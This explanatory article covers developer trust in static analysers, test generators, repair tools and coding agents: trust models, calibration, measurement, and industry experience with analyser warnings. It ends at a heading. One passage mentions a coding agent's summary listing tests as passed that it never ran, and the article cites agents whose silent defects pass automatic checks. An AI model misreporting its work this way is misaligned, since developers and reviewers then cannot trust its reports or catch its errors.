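# Developers' trust in automated software-engineering tools: what shapes it and what follows from it

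## What trust in a software tool means

Trust in a software-engineering tool is a developer's attitude that the tool will do what the developer needs, when the outcome is uncertain and depending on the tool could have bad consequences. Programmers have long depended on compilers and libraries that other people wrote. Much of their daily work now also consists of judging the warnings, tests, repairs and complete changes that tools produce. Research on the subject borrows most of its ideas from management theory, studies of pilots and plant operators, and philosophy, and these ideas are not always compatible.

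A developer maintains the refund code of an online shop. Static analysis, the automated inspection of source code for likely defects without running it, has produced a warning that a variable may be empty when the code uses it. The typical error here is a false positive, a warning about code that has no defect, or none she would fix. She then opens an automatically generated test that calls the refund function and compares the result with the test oracle, the value defined as correct. If the generator copied that value from the current output of code that has a bug, the test will pass now and fail once the bug is fixed.

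Her third decision concerns a patch from an automated program repair tool, which proposes code changes to fix a known defect. Such a patch can make a failing test pass without fixing the cause. Her last decision concerns a finished change to a dozen files from a coding agent, a language-model tool that carries out a multi-step programming task itself, editing files and running commands. An AI assistant only suggests code or answers questions while a person directs each step. She can check the warning by reading a few lines, but an error in the agent's change could be anywhere in work she did not watch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced silent defects, which passed the automatic checks, and sometimes visible failures. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects.

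### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people working with automated systems, treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, whether human or machine, expects it to help them reach a goal when they stand to lose if it fails. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, how far it deserves trust for a given task. A repair tool whose patches work nine times in ten is equally trustworthy whether or not developers trust it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output or leaving it unchecked.

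Lee and See use a model from social psychology to separate beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Beliefs about the tool shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A developer may trust a tool's warning but ignore it because the release goes out in ten minutes. She may also distrust the warning but obey it because her company's build system blocks the change until the warning disappears. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describe a similar case between colleagues, in which an employee cooperates with someone he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish that colleague for any harm.

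The acceptance rate, the share of a tool's suggestions that a developer takes, is the most convenient measure in the field, but it measures reliance rather than trust. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object to treating it as a measure of trust because time pressure, the task and the stakes also affect it. They add that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway. Their review also found that software-engineering papers rarely define trust.

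Specialists in automation also distinguish compliance from reliance. *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers* (Gardella, Bolton and Riggs, 2026) explains that compliance strictly means acting on a system's advice, while reliance means doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. Fixing the code under a warning would be compliance, and skipping a file because the analyser found nothing in it would be reliance. The looser usage, which calls both reliance, suits coding agents better because a developer who merges an agent's change unread both accepts the change and takes the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

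### The model from management research

Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations. Trust in their model is "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", whether or not the trusting party can monitor the other. It depends partly on how the trusted party looks from outside:

- **Ability** is competence in a particular domain. The developer may think an agent able to write form validation and unable to restructure a database.
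- **Benevolence** is the belief that the other party wants to do one good, apart from any profit motive. Software wants nothing, so the nearest equivalent is her view of the vendor, for instance whether she suspects that it tuned an assistant to increase paid usage.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, including a match between words and actions. An agent's closing summary might list tests as passed that the agent never ran.

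Trust depends partly on a person's propensity to trust, a stable trait that matters most before they have any evidence about the particular person or tool. For example, two colleagues might install the same repair tool, and one might merge its first patch after a glance while the other reads every line. A source label (what a reader is told, correctly or not, about who or what wrote a piece of code) may also affect judgement at this stage. People who are inclined to trust are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

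Perceived risk, the last element, is what a person thinks could be gained or lost in the situation, apart from their view of the trusted party. Mayer and colleagues propose that people take a risk when their trust exceeds the perceived risk. So the developer merges an agent's change to the help page but refuses a similar change to the refund code, even though she trusts the agent equally in both cases. Someone who saw only her merges might wrongly conclude that her trust had dropped.

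The model also explains why a consistent tool can still go unused. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who predictably punishes whoever brings bad news, so people don't bring him any. An analyser that flags every use of one harmless function is also predictable, and that predictability can give developers a reason not to use it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

For machines, Lee and See replace the personal qualities with three kinds of information: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the tool does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the tool works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intent. A developer who knows that a test generator is meant to catch future changes in behaviour will not expect it to find the bugs already in her code. Trust between people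 commonly starts from observed performance and only later rests on faith in the other's motives. Lee and See report that this order can reverse with automation, because a new user has a written description of the tool's purpose but no experience of its performance.

They are mainly interested, though, in whether trust is accurate. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the tool's actual reliability on the task at hand. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose three repair tools produce patches that hold up 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a developer estimates 75%, 78% and 80%. Her trust varies by only five points across tools whose reliability varies by 45, so its resolution is low. Her average estimate is within three points of the true average, but she overrates the worst tool by 25 points and underrates the best by 15. An average can therefore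 suggest good calibration while hiding both errors.

Specificity is how closely a developer's trust is tied to particular functions of a tool and to particular times or situations. With high functional specificity, a developer trusts an agent to rename a function across the codebase but not to handle concurrent payments. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes when the tool's capability changes, for example after the vendor replaces the underlying model or when a task involves old, undocumented code. With low specificity, she applies the same overall judgment of "the agent" that she formed last month to every task.

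Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits the trusted party, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A developer could trust a tool the right amount by luck, without good reasons. She could also study a careful-looking performance report that turns out to be forged, in which case her trust would be justified but not well-grounded.

### Overtrust, undertrust and automation bias

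Overtrust is trusting a tool more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust is trusting it less. Lee and See link overtrust to misuse and undertrust, which they call distrust, to disuse. In one of their examples, a navigation system malfunctioned and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. In programming, a developer misuses an agent by merging code she should have checked, and disuses an analyser by switching it off and losing its correct warnings. False alarms often cause disuse, according to the summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

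A single bad outcome does not prove overtrust. A developer who correctly believes that a tool is right 99 times in 100 will still sometimes get a wrong result, and whether she should have checked it depends on how much harm an error would do. The opposite mistake, inferring overtrust from behaviour without considering the outcome, is common in research on programmers. Gardella and colleagues point out that some studies count any acceptance of large amounts of generated code without reading it as over-reliance. If the code does exactly what the programmer needed, the same behaviour may be appropriate reliance.

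The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A person who acts on wrong advice from the system makes an error of commission. The developer makes this error if she rewrites correct refund code to satisfy a false positive, even though the surrounding lines show that the variable can never be empty. A person who overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm makes an error of omission, as the developer does if she skips a file because the analyser printed nothing about it.

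One such error can lead to others. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a review system in which agents write the description of a change and link it to the issue it addresses. In a scenario the paper considers, the change's author approves a wrong link without reading it, and later steps then summarise the change against the wrong issue and select reviewers with the wrong expertise. Nobody has measured how often this occurs.

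The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who has to answer for the result. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency, a related lapse in monitoring, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who reviews an agent's work between two other jobs is in that situation. Still, people sometimes choose not to check output. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular users of generative AI, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others knowingly skipped checks on low-stakes work, while some noticed a lapse only after the AI had failed in front of them.

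### The expected cycle

In both Mayer's model and Lee and See's, trust leads to reliance, reliance affects results, and results feed back into trust. Gardella and colleagues restate this loop for programmers, although their test on 27 novices found no link from trust to acting on suggestions. A developer starts with some level of trust in the tool, which influences how many of its suggestions she accepts. If the tool is reliable for the task, accepting them improves her work and her trust rises. Her work suffers if the tool is unreliable, and her trust should then fall. After enough repetitions, her trust ought to match the tool's reliability.

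Lee and See give reasons why trust may not come to match a tool's reliability. A person who distrusts a tool does not use it, and so never sees evidence that would raise the trust. People who trust a system highly monitor it less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Distrust is easier to correct with some tools than with others. An analyser keeps printing warnings while a developer ignores them, so when a customer later reports a bug, she can look back and find that the warning was right. An agent she has stopped using produces no output for her to check later.

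Results also affect her trust only if she notices them. A silent defect in the refund code looks like a success on the day she merges it, so it raises her trust when it should lower it. If the defect surfaces months later, she may no longer connect it with the agent. Whether she relies on the agent also depends on her workload, the effort of using the tool and her confidence in her own skill. An expert may therefore write the refund function herself even if she thinks well of the agent.

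### Whether anyone can trust a tool at all

Many philosophers would call everything described so far reliance. Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes trust from mere reliance by how it can go wrong: "Trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owners may be disappointed when it breaks but have not been betrayed by it. Trust on this account also requires relying on the other party's willingness to do the thing, and a static analyser has no such willingness.

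The objection also finds support in the model of trust that software researchers borrow from Mayer and colleagues, whose definition covers only parties that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. For AI, the dispute is also political. Baltes and colleagues report that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using it for ethics washing.

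Some philosophers also hold that monitoring rules out trust. On this view, a developer who reads every line of an agent's change relies on the agent without trusting it, even if she rates the agent highly. Mayer and colleagues avoid this consequence by defining trust so that it applies whether or not the trusting party can monitor the other.

Those who defend using the word "trust" for tools have several replies. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, but argue that it embodies those of its designers, so questions about a tool's purpose are partly about people. Baier's own wording also leaves some room, because it includes the phrase "or at least let down", which *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* observes that most of the later literature ignores. Some philosophers treat trust as a judgement that relying on someone carries little risk. That account extends easily to software, but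 critics object that it fails to separate trust from reliance.

Niemann and Schmid (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Coding*, add three arguments from practice. First, human values enter a system through its developers, laws and the people who supervise it. Second, users anthropomorphise tools, or attribute human traits to them, and human-like design, which invites this, is common in chatbots. Third, when Niemann and Schmid gave computer science students an adapted trust questionnaire, those who used code generators answered differently from those who did not. The second argument shows only that people treat software as something to trust, which Metzinger could accept and still deplore. The questionnaire result is more useful, though they say it does not prove that trust in AI exists.

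The narrower definition is enough for empirical work. A developer can hold an attitude about whether a tool will do what she needs, and that attitude can be wrong or differ from what she does, without the tool being capable of betrayal. The philosophers' distinction does predict that people will treat delegation to a machine somewhat differently, and an experiment that Lee and See describe supports this. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump both times. Their decision to delegate followed their trust more closely when they thought they were delegating to a machine. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but expect to carry it alone with a machine.

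## How researchers measure trust and what the measures miss

Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers ask developers how much they trust a tool, record what they do with its output, or take physical readings such as eye movements while they work. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty such measures and matched them to the parts of Mayer's model. Many questionnaires mix trust itself with beliefs about the tool's ability. Behaviour corresponds to risk-taking, which follows from trust but also depends on the risk a person sees. The most common measure was a scale that researchers had made up for their own study, often a single question about how much the participant trusted the system.

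### Questionnaires

One of the older scales comes from Muir's research on automated plant machinery. Gardella and colleagues adapted it for GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, and had novices answer from 0 to 10:

- **Competence:** how confident they were that Copilot could help with coding problems.
- **Predictability:** how confident they were that it would behave predictably.
- **Dependability:** how confident they were that it would help them avoid errors and bugs.
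- **Faith:** how confident they were that it would help with future programming for work or school.

Scores were stable, correlating at 0.93 between two ratings with no Copilot use in between. But a model that gave the four items equal weight, as a plain average does, fitted the data badly, so Gardella and colleagues gave them different weights. If a developer rates Copilot 9 for competence and 3 for dependability, an average of 6 hides the difference between the two ratings.

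*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) assembled the newer Trust in Explainable AI scale, or TXAI, mostly from items that overlap with earlier scales. Respondents rate how much they agree that the tool works well, that its outputs are predictable, that they feel safe relying on it for right answers and that they are wary of it. Another item, on how quickly the tool works, has little to do with trust. In *What Needs Attention?*, Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025) gave a four-item version to 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft. Those with higher scores also reported stronger intentions to use generative AI. This is some evidence that the scale measures something relevant, but both answers came from the same survey and neither shows what the developers did.

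Other scales measure beliefs about the tool. *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026) took an older questionnaire and replaced "the system" with "Copilot". One item states that Copilot's advice is as good as a highly competent person's. A developer could agree with that and still choose not to use Copilot on code that handles refunds.

Such rewording is common, and researchers rarely check whether the altered scale still works. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) checked the most popular scale, a twelve-item list by Jian and colleagues that treats distrust as the opposite of trust. In the study, 1,485 people watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Their answers fitted two separate dimensions, trust and distrust, much better than one. So a developer can find a coding agent reliable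 and still be wary of it, but a researcher who reverse-scores the distrust items and averages all the answers will record her as having moderate trust.

Researchers can use scores from any of these scales to compare people or follow one person over time. They cannot subtract a tool's reliability from the scores to find out who overtrusts it, because a trust score of 7 out of 10 does not mean that the developer expects the tool to be right 70% of the time.

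### Eye movements and brain activity

Physical measures may help researchers get around people's poor insight into their own attitudes. In automation research, looking more often or for longer at the area where the automation works suggests less trust. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to other measures, but advise against relying mainly on heart rate or skin conductance. Eye tracking is better suited to drivers using self-driving systems than to programmers, because generated code appears in the same window as everything else. Programmers may also look at a line of code for a long time only because it is hard to read. Some code-review experiments have still tracked reviewers' eyes while varying the label that says where the code came from.

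Studies that record developers' brain activity have so far still needed a questionnaire to measure trust. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, recorded the electrical brain activity of 11 people who worked once with Copilot Chat and once with the Cursor coding agent. They estimated mental load and motivation from the recordings, and measured trust with the TXAI scale after participants had finished both sessions. Participants who had used the agent on unfamiliar code and Copilot Chat on their own project reported more trust than those with the reverse pairing. The paper describes delegation to an agent as coinciding with higher trust, but the ratings cannot show that the agent raised anyone's trust, because everyone had already used both tools and the two groups had only five and six members.

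### Acceptance rates, edits and checking

Acceptance is far easier to record, since the programming environment can log it without interrupting anyone. The acceptance rate depends heavily on what counts as accepting. Users of Ansible Lightspeed, a code completion service, initially accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, but the rate fell to 49.1% when *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) excluded suggestions that users later deleted or heavily edited.

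Whether programmers accept a suggestion also depends on what they are doing at the time. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of Copilot, programmers accepted 98% of suggestions while putting off thought until later and 12% while thinking about new code to write. Their trust in Copilot can hardly have changed that much within a session. When they were putting off thought, they probably accepted suggestions to keep them for now and look at them later.

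Vendors can also raise the acceptance rate without increasing trust. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analyses 66,329 logged interactions to predict which suggestions developers will reject, so that the tool can hide them. If the predictions are reasonably accurate, the acceptance rate will rise even if nobody trusts the tool more.

In chat, it is often unclear what counts as accepting a suggestion. Partly for this reason, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires and written answers instead of counting acceptances in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*. Gardella and colleagues did count some chat actions, but only when participants used the built-in buttons, so they missed suggestions that participants read and typed in by hand.

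Time spent checking is also an imperfect measure of trust. Slow decisions and frequent checks usually suggest distrust, but Kohn and colleagues report some evidence that people also check more when they have too little to do. Researchers can also miss checks by looking in only one place. Schutz and colleagues' participants read the code when they worked with Copilot Chat but looked at the running application when they worked with the agent, so timing only code reading would have missed much of their checking.

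### The case against treating acceptance as trust

Baltes and colleagues argue that software researchers use the word "trust" without drawing on the theory behind it. In March 2025 they reviewed the top fifty Google Scholar results for each of six queries, covering software engineering, human-computer interaction and information systems (the study of technology in organisations), with and without AI terms. Of the 13 software-engineering papers that met their criteria, one built on Mayer's definition. All but four of the information-systems papers used an existing trust model. Human-computer interaction fell in between, with 11 of 24 papers referring to no such model.

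The other search covered 2,670 full papers published between 2022 and 2024 at three leading software-engineering conferences and in two journals. Only 58 had "trust" in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined the term, and one referred to an established model.

Three in 58 probably overstates how often papers neglect to define trust, because the search also caught words such as "trustworthy", and a paper that uses the term in passing hardly needs to define it. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed implicit definitions and that Google Scholar's ranking is opaque. Still, the contrast with information systems research is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

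They object that acceptance also depends on other influences, such as time pressure, and that an acceptance rate doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. They add that some of the papers that equate acceptance with trust have co-authors at companies that profit from adoption, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also describe "trust laundering", in which a developer accepts code she doubts because she trusts the tests and reviewers to catch any mistake. Her acceptance then reflects trust in her company's safeguards.

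The usage figures above support most of this. The complaint about deserved trust is a weaker objection to behavioural measures, because an ordinary questionnaire does not measure whether trust is deserved either. Behaviour also provides some evidence of trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that trust and reliance generally rise together, although the strength of the link varies widely. Baltes and colleagues themselves cite the view that behaviour can stand in for trust when researchers compare ways of presenting the same advice. Suppose a company shows explanations to a random half of its developers and their acceptance rate rises. Deadlines cannot explain the difference, since both halves have them. The explanations might have made suggestions quicker to read, though, so the company should also ask developers about trust. Comparing acceptance rates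 between different teams or tools provides much weaker evidence, because almost everything else differs too.

### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are correct. Ana accepts 72 correct suggestions and 3 wrong ones. Ben accepts 60 correct and 15 wrong.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all suggestions accepted | 75% | 75% |
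| Share of correct suggestions accepted | 72/80 = 90% | 60/80 = 75% |
| Share of wrong suggestions accepted | 3/20 = 15% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that are correct | 72/75 = 96% | 60/75 = 80% |
| Wrong decisions | 8 + 3 = 11 | 20 + 15 = 35 |

Ben did no better than if he had accepted 75 suggestions at random. Accepting every suggestion would have been better, with 20 wrong decisions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the acceptance rate for correct advice by the rate for wrong advice, which gives 6 for Ana and 1 for Ben.

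Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general readiness to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice, with accepted correct advice as a hit (rate H) and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm (rate F). The function z turns each rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations:

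- Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). For Ana this is 1.28 − (−1.04) = 2.32, and for Ben it is 0.67 − 0.67 = 0.
- The criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is −0.12 for Ana and −0.67 for Ben, and a lower number means a greater readiness to accept.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the criterion to define calibrated trust, so that a person over-relies if their criterion is too lenient for the stakes. In the standard model the best criterion satisfies d′ × c = ln(R × 20/80), where R is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong suggestion than to reject a correct one. Ana's criterion would be best if R were about 3. It is too lenient if a bug in the refund code is fifty times as bad as a lost suggestion, and too strict if she is writing a script she will delete tomorrow. Ben cannot tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, so no criterion would help him choose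 between them.

All these figures describe reliance. Calibration, as Lee and See define it, compares reliability with the attitude, so a researcher must also ask Ana and Ben how many of the 100 suggestions they expect to be correct, then measure the gap between each estimate and the actual 80. If both say 80, both are perfectly calibrated about the assistant as a whole, even though only Ana can pick out the bad suggestions. If Ana says 60, she undertrusts the assistant by 20 points, even though she chooses well. A finer test would ask for the probability that each suggestion is correct and check, for example, whether about 90% of the suggestions rated at 90% are correct.

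Counting accepted suggestions separately by whether they were correct or wrong can still mislead if a developer would have written the same code anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions and point out that agreement with the AI does not show how its advice influenced anyone. Twenty of the studies used designs with more than one step, which can record a person's own answer before the advice appears. Programmers seldom write their own version before seeing a suggestion. When an assistant completes a line that a developer was about to type, the log records an acceptance whatever the developer thinks of the assistant.

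### Why answers and actions diverge

Results from studies outside programming differ on how closely people's stated trust matches their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship and others that found large gaps. In one of the studies that found a large gap, people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and the researchers called the mismatch a "trust reliance paradox".

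Much of the apparent conflict between questionnaire answers and acceptances comes from differences in what they measure. A questionnaire usually covers the tool in general, while an acceptance concerns one suggestion at one moment. A developer may rate an assistant highly and reject its next ten suggestions because she is working on the one module it handles badly. She may also trust herself more than the tool, or answer the questionnaire an hour later and remember only the tool's last mistake.

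Trust also predicts use less well when mistakes have few consequences. In a study by Gardella and colleagues, novices' trust in Copilot did not predict how often they accepted its suggestions. The researchers think the most likely reason is that accepting carried so little risk. Participants could run ready-made tests on the code and undo whatever failed, so even someone who distrusted Copilot had little to lose by trying its suggestion.

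*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that opposite attitudes can lead to the same decision to rely on automation. For this reason, Kohn and colleagues recommend measuring both behaviour and self-reported trust. Disagreements between the two are worth investigating. If developers report low trust in a tool but often accept its output, checking may be easy, or management may have ordered everyone to use the tool.

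### What a study of calibration needs

To test whether developers' trust is calibrated, researchers have to know which outputs are correct. Nobody knows this for the outputs in a field log, and a passing test is weak evidence if the test is poor. Experimenters can plant defects, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, since someone who rejects everything would get full marks. It recommends mixing in material that is true but surprising and counting every needless correction. Darnell, O'Sullivan and Murphy (2025), in *Trust in AI*, propose a protocol for coding agents in which experienced programmers judge whether the generated code is right, state their confidence in that judgement and rate their trust in the result. If researchers also had an answer key, they could use those replies to test calibration directly.

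Participants also need a stake in the outcome. Gardella and colleagues paid a bonus to the top two scorers at each site, so participants could miss out on it by ignoring Copilot or by wasting time on its errors. In real projects, as Baltes and colleagues observe, the consequences of a defect often appear late and fall on reviewers, security staff or users. A short laboratory session doesn't reproduce this, and a developer who is careful when her own bonus is at stake may be less careful when somebody else will have to fix the bug.

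Finally, measuring trust only once misses how it changes. Shah and colleagues surveyed 71 students before a lecture and practice task with Copilot, straight afterwards, and again after a ten-day project, and found that average trust rose. The rise alone does not show whether the students' trust had come closer to the right level, because that depends on how often Copilot was right on their tasks. Researchers should also vary the tool's reliability. If an assistant is right 80% of the time throughout a study, a participant who estimates 80% out of habit looks perfectly calibrated, and researchers can discover this only by making the assistant less accurate and asking again.

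## Warnings from static analysis: evidence from companies that deployed it

Developers have long had to decide whether to believe warnings from static analysis tools. Coverity, a company that grew out of academic research, began selling an analyser in 2002, and Google and Facebook later deployed their own. All three have published accounts of how developers responded to the warnings. In each account, the analyser found real defects, but many developers ignored it, at least at first.

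### How false warnings come to outnumber true ones

Suppose an analyser checks 10,000 places in the online shop's code, and 100 of them contain a defect. It catches 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 2% of the other places. That produces 90 true warnings and 198 false ones (2% of 9,900), so only about 31% of the 288 warnings are true. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

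| Change to the example | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| The tool catches every defect | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| The tool flags only 0.1% of sound places | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Only 10 places contain a defect | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Catching more defects hardly raises the share of warnings that are true, because places in the code without a defect outnumber those with one by 99 to 1. The last row could describe a team that has fixed most of its bugs. Its analyser works as before, but a developer who still expects a third of the warnings to be true now trusts it too much.

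"False-positive rate" can mean the share of sound places in the code that the tool flags (2% here) or the share of its warnings that are false (69% here). Developers see only the warnings, so the company targets and survey answers below refer to the share of warnings that are false.

The tool can still be useful at a rate of 69%. If each warning takes ten minutes to check, all 288 take 48 hours, or 32 minutes for each defect found. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on refund code, and a developer who ignores every warning in that code is making a poor decision, however well she knows the tool's accuracy.

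A team could also use a language model to classify each warning and hide the ones it labels false. If the model hid 80% of the false warnings and 10% of the true ones, 81 true and about 40 false warnings would remain, so 67% of the warnings developers saw would be true. The combined tool would miss nine more defects, but developers wouldn't see the hidden warnings, so their trust would probably rise.

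### How many false warnings are too many

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), by the people who built Coverity's analyser, reports that a false-positive rate above 30% easily causes problems. People ignore the tool, and true warnings get lost among the false ones. The company aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. Early warnings mattered most, because customers tended to dismiss the tool if the first few (three is the article's guess) were false. If warnings are independent, a developer's first three from the analyser in the example above will all be false about one time in three, compared with less than one time in a hundred at a false-positive rate of 20%.

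Even a false-positive rate of 20% may be too high for most developers. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey and received 375 responses. Of those who answered, 90% would accept a false-positive rate of 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%.

Other answers in the same survey were less strict about false positives. When developers had to choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real problems, and 50.7% preferred to find more real problems. Yet when they ranked their difficulties with analysers, false positives came near the top and missed problems near the bottom, probably because developers see every false warning but seldom learn what the tool missed.

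The acceptable rate of false positives also depends on how much harm a flaw could do. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports a higher tolerance for them when a flaw could affect security or privacy. Facebook sends many of those warnings to security engineers, who can judge them better than most developers.

Google judges warnings mainly by how developers respond to them, rather than by whether they are correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) calls a warning an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it. A correct warning counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it and moves on, but a mistaken warning doesn't if it prompts her to make the code more readable. Tricorder, the system that shows analysis results to Google's developers during code review, allows each check up to 10% effective false positives.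 The article's first author chose that limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to have satisfied developers.

Counting a warning as false whenever developers don't act on it makes the people who write a check responsible for confusing messages, and saves them from having to establish whether every warning is true. But this rule can't be used to measure how well calibrated developers' trust is, because by definition they are never wrong to ignore a warning.

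### Correct warnings that developers call false

Coverity's staff often saw programmers reject true warnings. At one sales trial, the analyser found code that wrote past the end of an array. The programmer insisted that the C standard allowed this and, after a heated argument, proposed that they agree to disagree. The company describes a vicious cycle in which people who have little trust in the tool label complicated true warnings as false, and then trust it even less. The cycle could start even if every warning were true, if nobody understood them.

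Coverity had expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but gave up that hope because of this cycle. For many years it also left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. The tool could find these errors fairly easily, but staff could not explain them to many users. The company could, however, make the analysis that suppressed false warnings as complicated as it liked, because users never had to understand it.

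Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), interviewed 20 people, 16 of them professional developers at a large company. Nineteen felt that many tools don't give enough information to work out what the problem is, why it matters and what to do instead. Fourteen complained about how tools present their output. Some said they would mind the false positives and the number of warnings less if the presentation were better. Johnson, Pandita and colleagues, in *A Cross-Tool Study on Program Analysis Tool Notification Communication* (2016), identified 12 kinds of challenge that cause miscommunication between tools and developers, many of which affected both experienced and inexperienced developers.

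Developers at Google stopped reporting one warning as wrong after the team reworded it. The warning was for passing too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody had reported it as wrong because the number of placeholders in their text matched the number of values. But the function recognised only %s placeholders, and they had used other kinds, so the warning was right every time. The team added this fact to the message. There was no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason the reports stopped.

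Christakis and Bird found that developers expected analysers to help little with complicated defects, which are the hardest to explain. When asked which problems in their own work an analyser could have caught, 69% chose violations of best practice and only 30% chose reliability errors. Christakis and Bird interpret this as a lack of trust. But the developers may also have judged the analysers of 2016 accurately, since the study did not test what those tools would have caught. The answer matters because reliability errors caused 65% of the 256 serious service incidents they examined at Microsoft.

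Facebook's experience suggests that developers will act on complicated warnings under some conditions. Its analyser Infer can follow a fault through several functions and files. When the company looked at fixes for some kinds of bug in 2017, more than half were for faults that spanned more than one function.

### When the warning appears

Google tried three times to make FindBugs, a static analyser for Java, part of its developers' work. In 2006 it ran the tool every night and listed the results on a dashboard, which few people visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of these warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments in code review, but ended this in 2011. Developers had lost confidence in the tool because of effective false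 positives (warnings they saw but did not act on), and because each developer could change the settings, colleagues saw different results for the same code.

Facebook first ran Infer overnight on its entire Android codebase. Staff examined the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, but developers fixed almost none of the issues. Facebook then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review. The fix rate rose above 70%, although the analysis and its false-positive rate were unchanged.

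Facebook's developers said the overnight list of warnings made them stop one task and reconstruct the details of another. Old faults were also hard to assign to the right person, because whoever wrote the code might have left the company. During review, the developer who made the change is already thinking about that code. Johnson's interviewees had made similar complaints, and one of them said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it."

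The gap between almost zero and 70% is far too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but Facebook changed more than the timing. The nightly run covered all the existing code, while the review comments normally covered only problems that the proposed change had introduced. Google's surveys suggest that these are different kinds of problem. Developers there considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase. Testing and review had probably caught the more important errors by then. Facebook's 70% therefore reflects better timing, better targeting and perhaps more serious defects, but how much each contributed is unknown.

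Google's C++ compiler team noticed that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it fixed all existing cases of a problem and then turned the warning into an error that stops the build. Google does this only for checks that should never stop correct code. Developers have to fix these errors whether or not they trust the check, so a high fix rate is not evidence of trust.

### Offered fixes and ways to object

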